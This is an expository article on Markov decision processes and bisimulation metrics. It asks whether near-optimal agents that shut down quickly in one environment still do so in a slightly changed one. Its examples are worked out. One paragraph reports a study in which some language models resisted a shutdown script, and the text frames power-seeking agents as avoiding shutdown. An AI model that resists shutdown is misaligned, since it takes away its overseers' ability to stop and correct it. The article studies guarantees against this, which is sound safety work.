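# Bisimulation metrics and the stability of agent behaviour when a Markov decision process changes slightly

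## Markov decision processes, near-optimal policies and the question of small changes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses depend partly on chance. MDPs came from operations research in the 1950s and are now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the rewards it receives. A bisimulation metric measures the distance between two states, or two whole MDPs, by how much they differ in the rewards they yield and the states they lead to next.

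Such a distance is mainly used to work out what stays nearly the same when an MDP changes slightly. Suppose someone studies an agent in one MDP and then deploys it in a second MDP close to the first. The best available reward will be similar in both, but the agent's behaviour may not be, since two agents can earn almost the same reward in very different ways. For AI safety researchers, the behaviour of interest is often whether the agent shuts down.

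### States, actions, rewards and values

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P, rewards R and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, receives the reward R(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. If there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards and the transition probabilities can each be stored in a lookup table.

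Because the agent may go on collecting rewards for ever, the model adds them up using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a row of five cells in which the game stops at either end. Entering one of the end cells gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. At γ = 0.9 the highest expected return is 1 from the cell next to the goal, 0.9 from the cell before that and 0.81 from one further back. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so the two cells further off have a value of 0. At γ = 1 every route that eventually reaches the goal has a return of 1, so the agent gains nothing by taking a shorter one. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which means that at γ = 0.9 it is expected to last about ten steps.

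A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probabilities with which the agent takes each action. It is deterministic if it always picks one. The value V^π(s) is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The best value that any policy can reach from s is V*(s), and it satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

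The sum runs over all next states s′. The best value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected best value of the next state. For V^π, the same equation holds with an average over the policy's actions in place of the maximum. Although a value is a sum of infinitely many rewards, these one-step equations are enough to determine it. In a finite MDP, at least one deterministic policy attains V* from every state.

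Real agents are seldom exactly optimal, so a result about only optimal policies would be of little use. A policy π is ε-optimal if V^π(s) > V*(s) − ε for every state s, so its regret (the value the agent loses by following π instead of the best policy) is less than ε from any starting state. An MDP usually has many ε-optimal policies, and they need not resemble one another.

### Shutdown as the behaviour to preserve

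Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask what happens to such policies when the MDP changes slightly. Developers test an AI system in one environment and deploy it in another, and they want a guarantee that a system that was safe in the first will stay safe in the second. Gunter et al. use shutdown as their measure of safety. They argue that an agent that has been shut down cannot act and so has no power, which means that a power-seeking agent will avoid shutdown on nearly any definition of power.

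There is some evidence that the concern applies to existing systems, although researchers dispute how widely. Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of questions and told them partway through that their next request would call a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the findings suggest that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but most of the results for twelve of the models might well be evidence against widespread resistance.

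In an MDP, shutdown is a set of states, called the safe set, that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. A single state that the agent cannot leave is called absorbing. The modeller chooses the safe set, which can be a single "off" state or can include states in which the agent has handed control to humans for the rest of the run. The expected stopping time is the mean number of steps before the agent enters the safe set. Gunter and colleagues call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if this mean is at most N for every ε-optimal policy, from every starting state. Covering every ε-optimal policy matters because a developer who knows only that training produces near-optimal agents does not know which one it will produce.

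If every near-optimal agent shuts down soon in the MDP that the developer studied, does the same hold in a slightly different MDP, such as the one the agent faces in deployment? Gunter and colleagues prove that it does, with slightly weaker numbers, if the safe set meets one extra condition. They also give examples in which the result fails without that condition.

### A two-state example

A two-state MDP illustrates most of the main points. In state A, a task is pending. State T, "off", is absorbing, gives no reward, and is the only state in the safe set. In A, the agent can "work", which gives a reward of 1 and leads to T, or "wait", which gives a reward of 0 and keeps it in A. The discount factor is 0.9.

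The agent never receives a reward in T, so V*(T) = 0. In A, working immediately is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Waiting one step and then acting optimally is worth 0.9 × V*(A), which is less than V*(A), so waiting is never optimal. Hence V*(A) = 1, and the optimal agent works immediately and switches off.

Now take an agent that works with probability p each time it finds itself in A. Its value v from A satisfies v = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 × v, because with probability 1 − p it is back where it started, one step later. Solving for v gives

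v = p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

and the mean number of steps until the agent reaches T is 1/p.

| Probability of working, p | Value from A | Regret from A | Mean steps to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.769 | 0.231 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.908 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | never |

For the policy to be 0.1-optimal, v must exceed 0.9, which happens exactly when p > 0.09/0.19, or about 0.474. Every 0.1-optimal stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state) therefore shuts down within 0.19/0.09, or about 2.11, steps on average. Gunter and colleagues use whole numbers for N, so in their terms the example is (3, 0.1)-safe.

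These figures count the step on which the agent enters T. One of the formulas in Gunter and colleagues' paper sums the probabilities that the agent is still outside the safe set after one step, two steps and so on, but omits the term for step zero. It gives 1/p − 1, which would turn 2.11 into 1.11. Either convention works for comparing two MDPs, as long as both use the same one.

The bound comes entirely from discounting, which makes a delayed reward worth less. For a general ε below 1 it is (1 + 9ε)/(1 − ε) steps, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.01 and 11 for ε = 0.5. As ε approaches 1 the bound grows without limit, and for any ε above 1 even the agent that never works counts as ε-optimal. An agent that barely discounts the future can also be very nearly optimal and still be slow to stop. With γ = 0.99 in place of 0.9, a 0.1-optimal agent can take up to about 12.1 steps on average, because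 each step of waiting now reduces the discounted reward by only a hundredth.

The bound also requires the policy to be near-optimal from every state. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Methods and Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as one of the strongest notions of near-optimality, and some other work uses the expected loss over a distribution of starting states instead. Suppose half the runs in the example began in T, where no loss is possible. An average loss below 0.1 would then allow a loss of almost 0.2 from A. The probability of working would only have to exceed 0.286, and the mean stopping time from A could come close to 3.5 steps.

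The restriction to stationary policies matters even more. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) allows a policy to base each action on the whole history of states and actions so far. If the agent can do this and can also randomise, the bound no longer holds. For example, an agent could work on the first step with probability 0.95 and otherwise wait for ever. Its value from A is 0.95, which is within 0.1 of the optimum, but its expected stopping time is infinite. A stationary policy cannot behave like this, because it chooses its action in A the same way on every visit. Gunter and colleagues handle memory by including its contents in the state. "A, after one wait" is then a separate state, the policy has to be near-optimal from there too, and the bound of 2.11 steps holds again.

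### Why comparing the tables is not enough

The obvious way to measure how much an MDP has changed is to subtract the old transition probabilities from the new ones, entry by entry. This can be useful when both models have the same states. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) bounds the distance between a state in one MDP and the same state in another. The bound depends on the difference in rewards and on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities. It applies only to pairs of MDPs with the same states and actions.

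Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, survey ways of judging whether an agent can reuse in one task what it learned in another. They report that researchers usually assume the two tasks share their states and actions. Without that assumption, somebody has to map the states of one model to the states of the other. This requires knowing how the tasks are related, not just that they are, and in a new deployment nobody may have worked that out.

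Even a harmless change to the example can make an entry-by-entry comparison impossible. Suppose that tasks in deployment sit in one of two queues, which the modeller records as states A1 and A2. In both states, "work" gives a reward of 1 and leads to T, while "wait" gives a reward of 0 and moves the task to the other queue. The same rewards are still available after the same delays, and the optimal agent still works at once. But the new table has three states and the old one has two, so we cannot subtract one from the other entry by entry.

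Adding an empty row to the old table does not help. Suppose A1 takes the place of A. In the old model, "wait" leads from A back to A with probability 1, while in the new one it leads from A1 back to A1 with probability 0. The total variation distance for that action is therefore 1, the maximum, although the two models behave identically. The problem is that this comparison counts A1 and A2 as different states even though the agent can achieve the same results from either.

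Bisimulation, an exact notion of equivalence, groups A1 with A2, but a slight change in a single probability breaks the equivalence. For that reason, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, judged bisimulation too stringent and used a distance instead. Gunter and colleagues build on that distance because it doesn't require the states of the two MDPs to be matched in advance or either MDP to have a particular number of states, though both must have the same set of actions.

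### From distance to stopping time

The argument about shutdown starts with a distance between states that compares what they lead to and ignores their labels, and uses it to define a distance between whole MDPs. If two MDPs are close, each state of one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same optimal value. Close values don't determine which actions an agent takes, so the argument must also take any near-optimal policy in the new MDP, construct a matching policy for the old one, and show that it is near-optimal there. In the old MDP, which the developer has studied, every near-optimal policy reaches the safe set within N steps on average. The last step is to transfer that bound to the new MDP, where the states and transition probabilities are slightly different and these differences can add up over the whole run.

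## How a bisimulation metric measures the distance between two states

In the two-queue version of the example, an observer who saw only the agent's actions and rewards could never tell whether it had started from A1 or A2. Computer scientists call such states bisimilar. A bisimulation metric replaces this yes-or-no relation with a number, which is zero for bisimilar states and small for nearly bisimilar ones.

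### Exact bisimulation

A bisimulation sorts the states of an MDP into classes. For each action, any two states in the same class must yield the same reward and have the same total probability of moving into each class. Their probabilities of reaching particular states within a class may differ. For example, "Wait" leads from A1 to A2 and from A2 to A1, which is allowed because A1 and A2 belong to the same class.

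Two states are bisimilar if some sorting of this kind puts them together. The useful sorting is the coarsest, with as few classes as possible, because giving every state its own class always meets the conditions but merges nothing. We can find the coarsest sorting by starting with all the states in one class and splitting a class whenever two of its members differ. In the two-queue example, "work" gives a reward of 1 in A1 and A2 but 0 in T, so T must be split off. From both A1 and A2, "work" leads to T's class and "wait" leads to the class they share, so no further split is needed. Merging A1 with A2 gives back the original two-state MDP.

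Robin Milner and David Park developed bisimulation around 1980 in concurrency theory, the study of programs that run side by side, for systems without probabilities. Larsen and Skou (1989) adapted it to systems with random transitions in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, and published the full version in 1991. AI researchers wanted to use it to shrink MDPs that were too large to solve. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that finds the coarsest suitable partition of the states and builds a smaller MDP from it. In 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of equivalence between states and concluded that bisimulation, with the condition on rewards added, was the most appropriate.

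Bisimilar states have the same optimal value V*. Whatever the agent can earn from one, it can also earn from the other by taking the same actions, since the rewards match at every step and the next states are again bisimilar.

### A small change breaks the equivalence

In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup use an MDP with four states and a single action to show how fragile bisimilarity is. States s and t lead to u with probabilities p and q respectively, and otherwise to v. The reward is 0 in s, t and u. If it is also 0 in v, all four states are bisimilar, because the agent never earns any reward.

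Now give v a small positive reward. State v drops out of the common class, however small the reward is. States s and t remain bisimilar only if p and q are exactly equal. If p = 0.5, they are not bisimilar when q = 0.51, or even when q = 0.500001. The relation therefore does not distinguish a pair of states that differ by one part in a million from a pair that have nothing in common. Modellers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and two estimates will almost never agree exactly.

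One remedy, proposed by Dean, Givan and Leach in 1997, allows a class to contain states whose transition probabilities are merely close. The merged model is then no longer an ordinary MDP, because its probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup kept ordinary MDPs and defined a distance between states.

A bisimulation metric must be zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it must change smoothly with the rewards and transition probabilities. Without the second requirement, the metric could assign 0 to every bisimilar pair and 1 to every other pair, which would be no better than bisimulation itself. The absolute difference is enough to compare rewards. Comparing transition probabilities requires a distance between distributions over next states that also accounts for how similar those states are.

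### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance, measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution over states into another. Moving an amount m of probability from state x to state y adds m · d(x, y) to the total, where d(x, y) is the distance between the two states. The Wasserstein distance between distributions P and Q, written W_d(P, Q), is the smallest total over all ways of turning P into Q.

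Take three states x, y and z, where x and y are 0.1 apart and z is 0.8 from both. P puts half its probability on x and half on z, while Q puts half on y and half on z. The plan with the least movement, measured as probability times distance, leaves the half on z where it is and moves the half on x to y, so W_d(P, Q) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Moving the half on x to z and the half on z to y would give a total movement of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The total variation distance between P and Q is 0.5, because half of the probability has to move and total variation doesn't account for how close x and y are.

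A second method gives the same quantity, and the proof of the value bound depends on it. This method assigns each state a score, such that no two scores differ by more than the distance between their states, and finds the largest possible difference between the average score under P and the average score under Q. Moving a unit of probability from one state to another changes the total score by at most the distance between them, so the difference between the averages is never more than a plan's total distance, weighted by the probability moved. In the example, scores of 0.1 for x, 0 for y and 0.1 for z give averages of 0.1 under P and 0.05 under Q. The difference is 0.05, which equals the smallest weighted total that any plan can achieve.

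This is no accident. By a theorem named after Leonid Kantorovich and Gennady Rubinstein, the largest difference that any permitted prices can produce always equals the least cost of transport. The pricing problem is called the dual of the transport problem. (The 2004 paper uses the two labels the other way round, with pricing as the "primal" problem and transport as the "dual".)

### The distance that refers to itself

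The cost of transport depends on distances between states, and distances between states are what the metric is supposed to supply. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup deal with this by using one distance in both places. Write P(s, a) for the distribution over next states after action a in state s. The bisimulation metric d is the function that satisfies, for every pair of states s and t,

d(s, t) = max over a of [ c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T · W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

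Two states are far apart if some action earns different rewards in them or leads from them to next states that are far apart. The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to at most 1. Rewards can always be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and then no distance exceeds 1. The usual choice is c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ. Some later papers, including *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021), leave out c_R. Their distances equal d divided by 1 − γ, which makes them ten times as large when γ = 0.9.

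Like the Bellman equation, this equation has the unknown on both sides, and the same method solves it. The method starts with d₀ = 0 for every pair of states. Substituting d₀ into the right-hand side gives d₁, substituting d₁ gives d₂, and so on. The first round counts only the immediate rewards, and each further round includes one more step. In the four-state example, if γ = 0.9, v gives a reward of 0.1, and u and v each lead only back to themselves, the distance between u and v is 0.01 after one round, 0.019 after two and 0.0271 after three, and it approaches 0.1.

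Repeating the update converges to a single solution because each round brings any two candidate distances closer together. Suppose two candidates differ by at most δ for every pair of states. A transport plan moves one unit of probability in total, so the average distance it moves that probability differs by at most δ between the candidates, and so does the Wasserstein distance. The right-hand side multiplies this by c_T, so each round shrinks the largest difference by at least the factor c_T. A round leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would contradict this shrinkage, and there can be only one. If every distance starts at zero, the error after n rounds is at most c_T to the power n. With c_T = 0.9, the error falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds.

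*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* reaches the same solution by a different argument. Increasing the distance between any two states never lowers a transport distance, so the sequence d₀, d₁, d₂, … never decreases, and since it can't exceed 1, it converges. This argument gives the smallest solution, and the shrinking argument shows that it is the only one.

The distance between s and t can now be calculated from the distance between u and v. The rewards of s and t are equal, and turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.01 of the probability between u and v, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009. This is less than a thousandth of the largest possible distance, whereas bisimulation would only classify s and t as different. The distance shrinks in proportion to the gap between q and 0.5, reaching zero when they are equal.

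### Distance zero means bisimilar

The distance d(s, t) is zero exactly when s and t are bisimilar. Suppose first that they are bisimilar. The iteration starts with all distances at zero. Now suppose the distance is still zero within every bisimulation class after some round. For each action, s and t have equal rewards and send equal probability into each class, so we can turn one distribution into the other by moving probability only within classes, where the distance is zero. The distance between s and t is therefore also zero after the next round, and in the limit.

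Conversely, suppose that d(s, t) = 0. Every term in the maximum must then be zero, so the rewards agree, and some plan turns one distribution over next states into the other by moving probability only between states at distance zero. So if we group together all states at distance zero from one another, s and t send the same probability into each group. This grouping meets both conditions for a bisimulation, so s and t are bisimilar.

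The second half of the argument holds only if both weights are positive. As printed, the theorem in the 2004 paper also allows weights of zero, but with c_R = 0 the iteration stays at zero, so the distance between any two states would be zero whatever their rewards. This is a slip only in the theorem's statement, since the paper introduces both weights as positive.

### Close states have close optimal values

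The metric is useful mainly because of one inequality. If γ ≤ c_T, then for every pair of states

c_R · |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

With the usual weights, the optimal values of two states can differ by at most their distance divided by 1 − γ.

We prove the inequality by induction, running the iteration for d in step with one for V*. The iteration for V* starts from V₀ = 0 and puts each estimate into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. At the start, both sides of the inequality are zero. Suppose that after n rounds c_R · |V_n(x) − V_n(y)| ≤ d_n(x, y) for all states x and y. We need to show that the inequality also holds after round n + 1.

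The new values of s and t are both maxima over the same actions. Two such maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference for any single action, so

c_R · |V_{n+1}(s) − V_{n+1}(t)| ≤ max over a of [ c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_R · γ · |Σ (P(x | s, a) − P(x | t, a)) · V_n(x)| ]

where the sum runs over all next states x. The reward term is already the one in the definition of d. The other term compares the average of V_n under two distributions, which is where the dual of the transport problem comes in. Give each state x the price (c_R · γ / c_T) · V_n(x). Because γ ≤ c_T, two prices differ by at most c_R · |V_n(x) − V_n(y)|, and by assumption this is at most d_n(x, y). The prices are therefore permitted, and the difference between their averages cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance computed with d_n. Multiplying by c_T shows that the second term is at most c_T times that Wasserstein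 distance. The whole right-hand side is then at most d_{n+1}(s, t), and letting n grow without limit gives the result for V* and d.

The condition γ ≤ c_T is necessary. Take two states that each lead only back to themselves, one with a reward of 0 per step and the other with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0 and 10. If c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.5, the distance between them solves d = 0.1 + 0.5d, which gives 0.2. This is less than c_R times the gap in value, which is 1, because the metric discounts later differences more heavily than the agent discounts later rewards. The theorem in the 2004 paper requires γ < c_T, which would exclude the usual choice c_T = γ, but the proof only uses γ ≤ c_T. Ferns and Precup (2014), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*, state the result for γ ≤ c_T.

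In the running example, we can work out the distance between A, where the task is pending, and T, the "off" state. "Work" pays 1 in A and 0 in T, and from both it leads to T, so it contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. "Wait" pays 0 in both and leaves the agent where it is, so it contributes 0.9 × d(A, T). Hence

d(A, T) = max(0.1, 0.9 · d(A, T)) = 0.1

The optimal values are V*(A) = 1 and V*(T) = 0. The left side of the inequality is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which equals the distance, so the bound is tight. The bound is also tight for s and t in the four-state example, whose values are 0.45 and 0.441.

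The distance between A and T is only 0.1 on a scale that ends at 1, even though the agent is running in one state and switched off in the other. This is because the metric measures only differences in immediate and future reward, and the two states differ by a single reward of 1. The formula doesn't use whether a state belongs to the safe set. With γ = 0.99, the distance would be 0.01.

The inequality holds for optimal values, but Castro and colleagues point out that it can fail for the values under another policy. The two queues are a simple example. A1 and A2 behave identically, so the distance between them is zero. But an agent that works in A1 and waits in A2 gets a value of 1 from A1 and 0.9 from A2, because waiting loses it one step.

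These results also hold when there are infinitely many states, although the proofs are harder. A robot's position, for instance, can vary continuously, so sums over states become integrals and the linear programs above have infinitely many variables. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), first presented in 2005, replaces the linear programming in the earlier proofs with measure theory and a more general duality theorem. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup gave a fuller treatment in 2011. In Ferns and Precup's restatement of the results, if there are finitely many actions and rewards are between 0 and 1, there is again exactly one solution that never exceeds 1. It is again zero exactly for bisimilar states, and it satisfies the same inequality.

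### Why the bound can be loose

A second two-state MDP shows how far the bound can be from the true difference in value. In the "working" state, both actions give a reward of 0. "Stop" moves the agent to the "off" state, and "go on" keeps it in "working". In "off", every action gives a reward of 1 and the agent stays there. With γ = 0.9, "off" has a value of 10. The best plan from "working" is to stop at once, which has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the true difference is 1.

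"Stop" contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. "Go on" contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, because the next states to compare are the same two. The distance d is the larger of these contributions, which is always the second, so d = 0.1 + 0.9d. This gives d = 1, the largest possible distance. The bound on the gap in value is therefore 1/0.1 = 10, ten times the real gap. If "stop" were the only action, the distance would be 0.1 and the bound would be exact.

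The bound becomes loose at the step of the proof that compares the two maxima. The best action is worth 9 in "working" and 10 in "off", a difference of 1. But "go on" followed by optimal play is worth 8.1 in "working", 1.9 less than in "off", and the inequality uses this larger difference. Because "go on" leads back to the same pair of states, the excess builds up each round until the bound reaches 10. This is the gap for an agent that never stops, which earns nothing starting from "working" and 10 starting from "off". No good policy behaves like this, but the definition takes the maximum over all actions.

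Ferns and Precup prove that a bisimulation metric is the optimal value function of another MDP. This second MDP runs two copies of the original at once, one from s and one from t, and a controller chooses a single action for both at every step. The controller's reward is c_R times the difference between the two copies' rewards, discounted by c_T per step. The random moves of the copies can be linked in various ways, for instance so that both tend to land in similar states, and we take the link that keeps the controller's total lowest. The highest total the controller can then reach is d(s, t). In the stop-or-go-on example, the controller chooses "go on" every time and collects 0.1 per step for ever, which adds up to 1 after discounting.

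Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this property pessimism because the metric compares states under all actions, "even pathologically bad ones". In his example, two states have the same optimal value, 10K when γ = 0.9, where K is the size of a reward. The best action is *a* in one state and *b* in the other. Without the weight c_R, the distance between the states is also 10K, so increasing K makes the distance arbitrarily large while the optimal values remain equal.

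The metric is pessimistic in Castro's example partly because it compares each action only with the action of the same name. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden removed this restriction in 2009 with lax bisimulation, which can match action a in one state with action b in the other. Under lax bisimulation, Castro's two states are at distance zero. Castro notes that it can still be pessimistic in other cases. In the stop-or-go-on example, the distance is still 1 whichever action in "off" we match with "go on", because every action in "off" has the same effect.

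Castro's alternative compares states under one chosen policy, which avoids the bad actions but supports no claims about other policies. He grants that pessimism is desirable for some purposes, such as guaranteeing safe behaviour. A small distance under the original metric is strong evidence that two states are similar, because it covers every action, including those the agent is not expected to take. A large distance is much weaker evidence that they differ, since it may come entirely from an action that no near-optimal agent would take often.

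### The 2004 grid experiment

In practice, the bounds are looser for some MDPs than for others. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a small test on a five-by-five grid, which the authors call a toy. The agent can move in four directions or stay. Moving south gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the row, moving east gives between 0.5 and 0.59 depending on the column, and staying in the south-east corner gives 1. All other rewards are 0.

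The aim was to merge similar cells and see how much accuracy was lost. The authors computed the distance between every pair of cells and then formed clusters. They took one cell as the seed of the first cluster and started a new cluster whenever a cell was further than a tolerance ε from all existing seeds. Each cluster became one state of a smaller MDP, whose rewards and transition probabilities were averages over its cells. They solved the smaller MDP and compared its optimal values with those of the full grid, for a range of tolerances and for γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. (This ε is a distance between states and has nothing to do with the ε of an ε-optimal policy.)

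The first of the two metrics is d, with the usual weights. The second replaces the Wasserstein distance with the total variation distance, taken over bisimulation classes instead of single states. The second metric is never smaller than d, so the value bound also holds for it, and it is much quicker to compute because its definition isn't recursive.

At low γ the two metrics produced similar clusters. At high γ, d merged the cells gradually as the tolerance rose, while the total variation metric jumped from merging none to merging the whole grid into one state. The four-state example suggests why. The distance d between u and v is 0.1, since v's reward is only slightly higher than u's. Under the total variation metric the distance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91, because u and v lead to different classes and the metric ignores how similar those classes are. When γ is high, this all-or-nothing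 comparison of classes gets nearly all the weight. Many pairs of states that are not bisimilar then have distances near the maximum, and no tolerance separates the similar pairs from the rest.

The experiment also compared the actual errors with two upper bounds derived from the value inequality. The finer bound uses the average distance from each cell to the other cells in its cluster. The cruder one uses only the tolerance ε and limits the error to 2ε / (c_R · (1 − γ)). The finer bound was much tighter and rose and fell with the actual error, so it was a reasonable guide to which tolerances were risky. But both bounds became looser as γ increased.

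The cruder bound grows quickly as γ increases. With c_R = 1 − γ, it equals 2ε / (1 − γ)², which is about 2.5ε at γ = 0.1, 8ε at γ = 0.5 and 200ε at γ = 0.9. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10 when γ = 0.9, so the bound is informative only if the tolerance ε is below 0.05.

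## How two whole MDPs are compared

The bisimulation metric measures the distance between two states of one MDP. A developer with separate models of the test and deployment environments needs distances between states of different MDPs, and then a single distance between the two whole MDPs.

### Two MDPs in one table

The easiest way to get such distances is to combine the two MDPs into one. Their disjoint union contains the states of both, keeps every reward and transition probability, and adds no transitions between the two halves. If both MDPs have the same actions and discount factor, the union is an ordinary MDP, and d gives the distance between any two of its states, even when they come from different halves. Tao, Xu and You recount in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that Phillips used this construction to study policy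 transfer, in which an agent reuses a policy from one MDP in another.

Many of the distances in the union are unnecessary. A state in the first half leads only to states in the first half, and a state in the second half only to states in the second. When we compare a state s from the first half with a state t from the second, every transport plan therefore moves probability from first-half states to second-half states, and distances within a half never enter the calculation. Leaving them out gives the cross-model distance d′. For a state s of an MDP M₁ and a state t of an MDP M₂,

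d′(s, t) = max over a of [ c_R · |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + c_T · W_d′(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a)) ]

This is the definition of d with the rewards and probabilities of s taken from M₁ and those of t from M₂. *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (Castro and Precup, 2010) used bisimulation distances between two tasks to decide which actions to copy from the solution of a small task to a large one. *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) defined d′, without the weight c_R, for MDPs it calls homogeneous. The states of such MDPs are described in the same way (by grid position, for instance), their actions correspond one to one, and their rewards for reaching the same goals are equal. Of these conditions, the formula requires only the correspondence between actions.

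Song and colleagues carried over from the single-MDP case the claim that the equation for d′ has exactly one solution. Gunter and colleagues proved it for two MDPs with the same contraction argument used for d. Because the solution is unique, the disjoint union and the direct definition give the same distances between states from different MDPs.

Tao and colleagues still prefer the direct definition, partly because it involves fewer pairs. Two MDPs with 100 states each give 10,000 pairs, while the union gives 40,000 if we count every ordered pair. They also prefer it for proofs, because the union gives no direct way to bound the distance by how much the transition table has changed. States in different halves of the union never share a next state, so the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is always 1, even if the two MDPs are copies of each other.

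### Properties of the cross-model distance

The usual requirements for a metric don't quite apply to d′. For instance, a metric's distance from a state to itself must be zero, but d′ always compares states from different MDPs. Tao and colleagues prove that d′ satisfies substitutes for these requirements.

Symmetry is the simplest property. The distance from s to t equals the distance from t to s because neither the difference in rewards nor the transport cost depends on which MDP comes first.

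The triangle inequality involves three MDPs. If u is any state of a third MDP, then

d′(s, t) ≤ d′(s, u) + d′(u, t)

The proof is again by induction on the rounds. Suppose the triangle inequality holds after some round. We take the plan that moves the next-state distribution of s onto that of u with the least total distance, and the plan that does the same from u to t. We can chain the two plans, so that probability that went from x to z and then from z to y goes straight from x to y. By assumption, the distance from x to y is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to y, so the total distance for the chained plan is at most the sum of the totals for the two plans. Differences in reward also obey the triangle inequality, so the inequality for states holds after the next round. Gunter and colleagues' proof assumes the inequality for transport distances, and this induction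 proves it. In practice, a developer who knows how far the test model is from a simulator, and how far the simulator is from the deployment model, can add the two distances to get an upper limit on the distance between the test and deployment models.

The bound on optimal values also carries over. If γ ≤ c_T, then

c_R · |V₁*(s) − V₂*(t)| ≤ d′(s, t)

where V₁* and V₂* are the optimal values in the two MDPs. The proof differs from the one for a single MDP only in that the prices in the dual problem now come from two lists, one for the states of M₁ and one for those of M₂. A price from the first list may exceed a price from the second by at most the distance between the two states, and the successive estimates of V₁* and V₂*, suitably scaled, meet this condition.

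### A worked perturbation: the slip

In the two-state example, suppose that "work" sometimes fails to switch the agent off. It still pays 1, but afterwards the agent moves to "off" with probability 0.95 and stays where it was with probability 0.05. "Wait" works as before. We can call this change the slip, and write A′ and T′ for the states of the new MDP. With γ = 0.9 and the usual weights, the distances are:

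| Old state | Distance to A′ (pending) | Distance to T′ (off) |
|---|---|---|
| A (pending) | 0.0047 | 0.1 |
| T (off) | 0.1047 | 0 |

T and T′ are at distance zero because neither yields a reward or leads to another state. The distance x between T and A′ comes from "work", which pays 0 in T and 1 in A′. "Work" leaves the agent in A′ with probability 0.05, so x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 0.1047. "Work" pays the same in A and A′, but with probability 0.05 the agent stays in A′ in the new MDP where it would move to T in the old one. This contributes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1047 = 0.0047 to the distance between A and A′. "Wait" contributes only 0.9 times that distance, so it never sets the maximum.

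The value bound for A and A′ is 0.0047 divided by 0.1, or 0.047. The new optimal value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × V, so V is 1.047. It rises because an agent that slips can collect the reward again. The true change is 0.047, so the bound is exact.

### From states to whole MDPs

Song and colleagues turn the distances between states into a distance between MDPs in two ways. One uses the Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of points are. For each state of either MDP we find the nearest state of the other, and d_H is the largest of these nearest distances:

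d_H(M₁, M₂) = max { max over s of min over t of d′(s, t), max over t of min over s of d′(s, t) }

For the slip, A and A′ are each other's nearest states, at distance 0.0047. T and T′ are also each other's nearest states, at distance 0, so d_H = 0.0047. For the change from one queue to two, d_H = 0 because A1 and A2 are both at distance 0 from A. Several states can share a counterpart, so the two MDPs need not be the same size.

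If d_H is small, every state in either MDP has a counterpart in the other whose optimal value differs by at most d_H / c_R. As with d, this holds whether or not either state belongs to the safe set.

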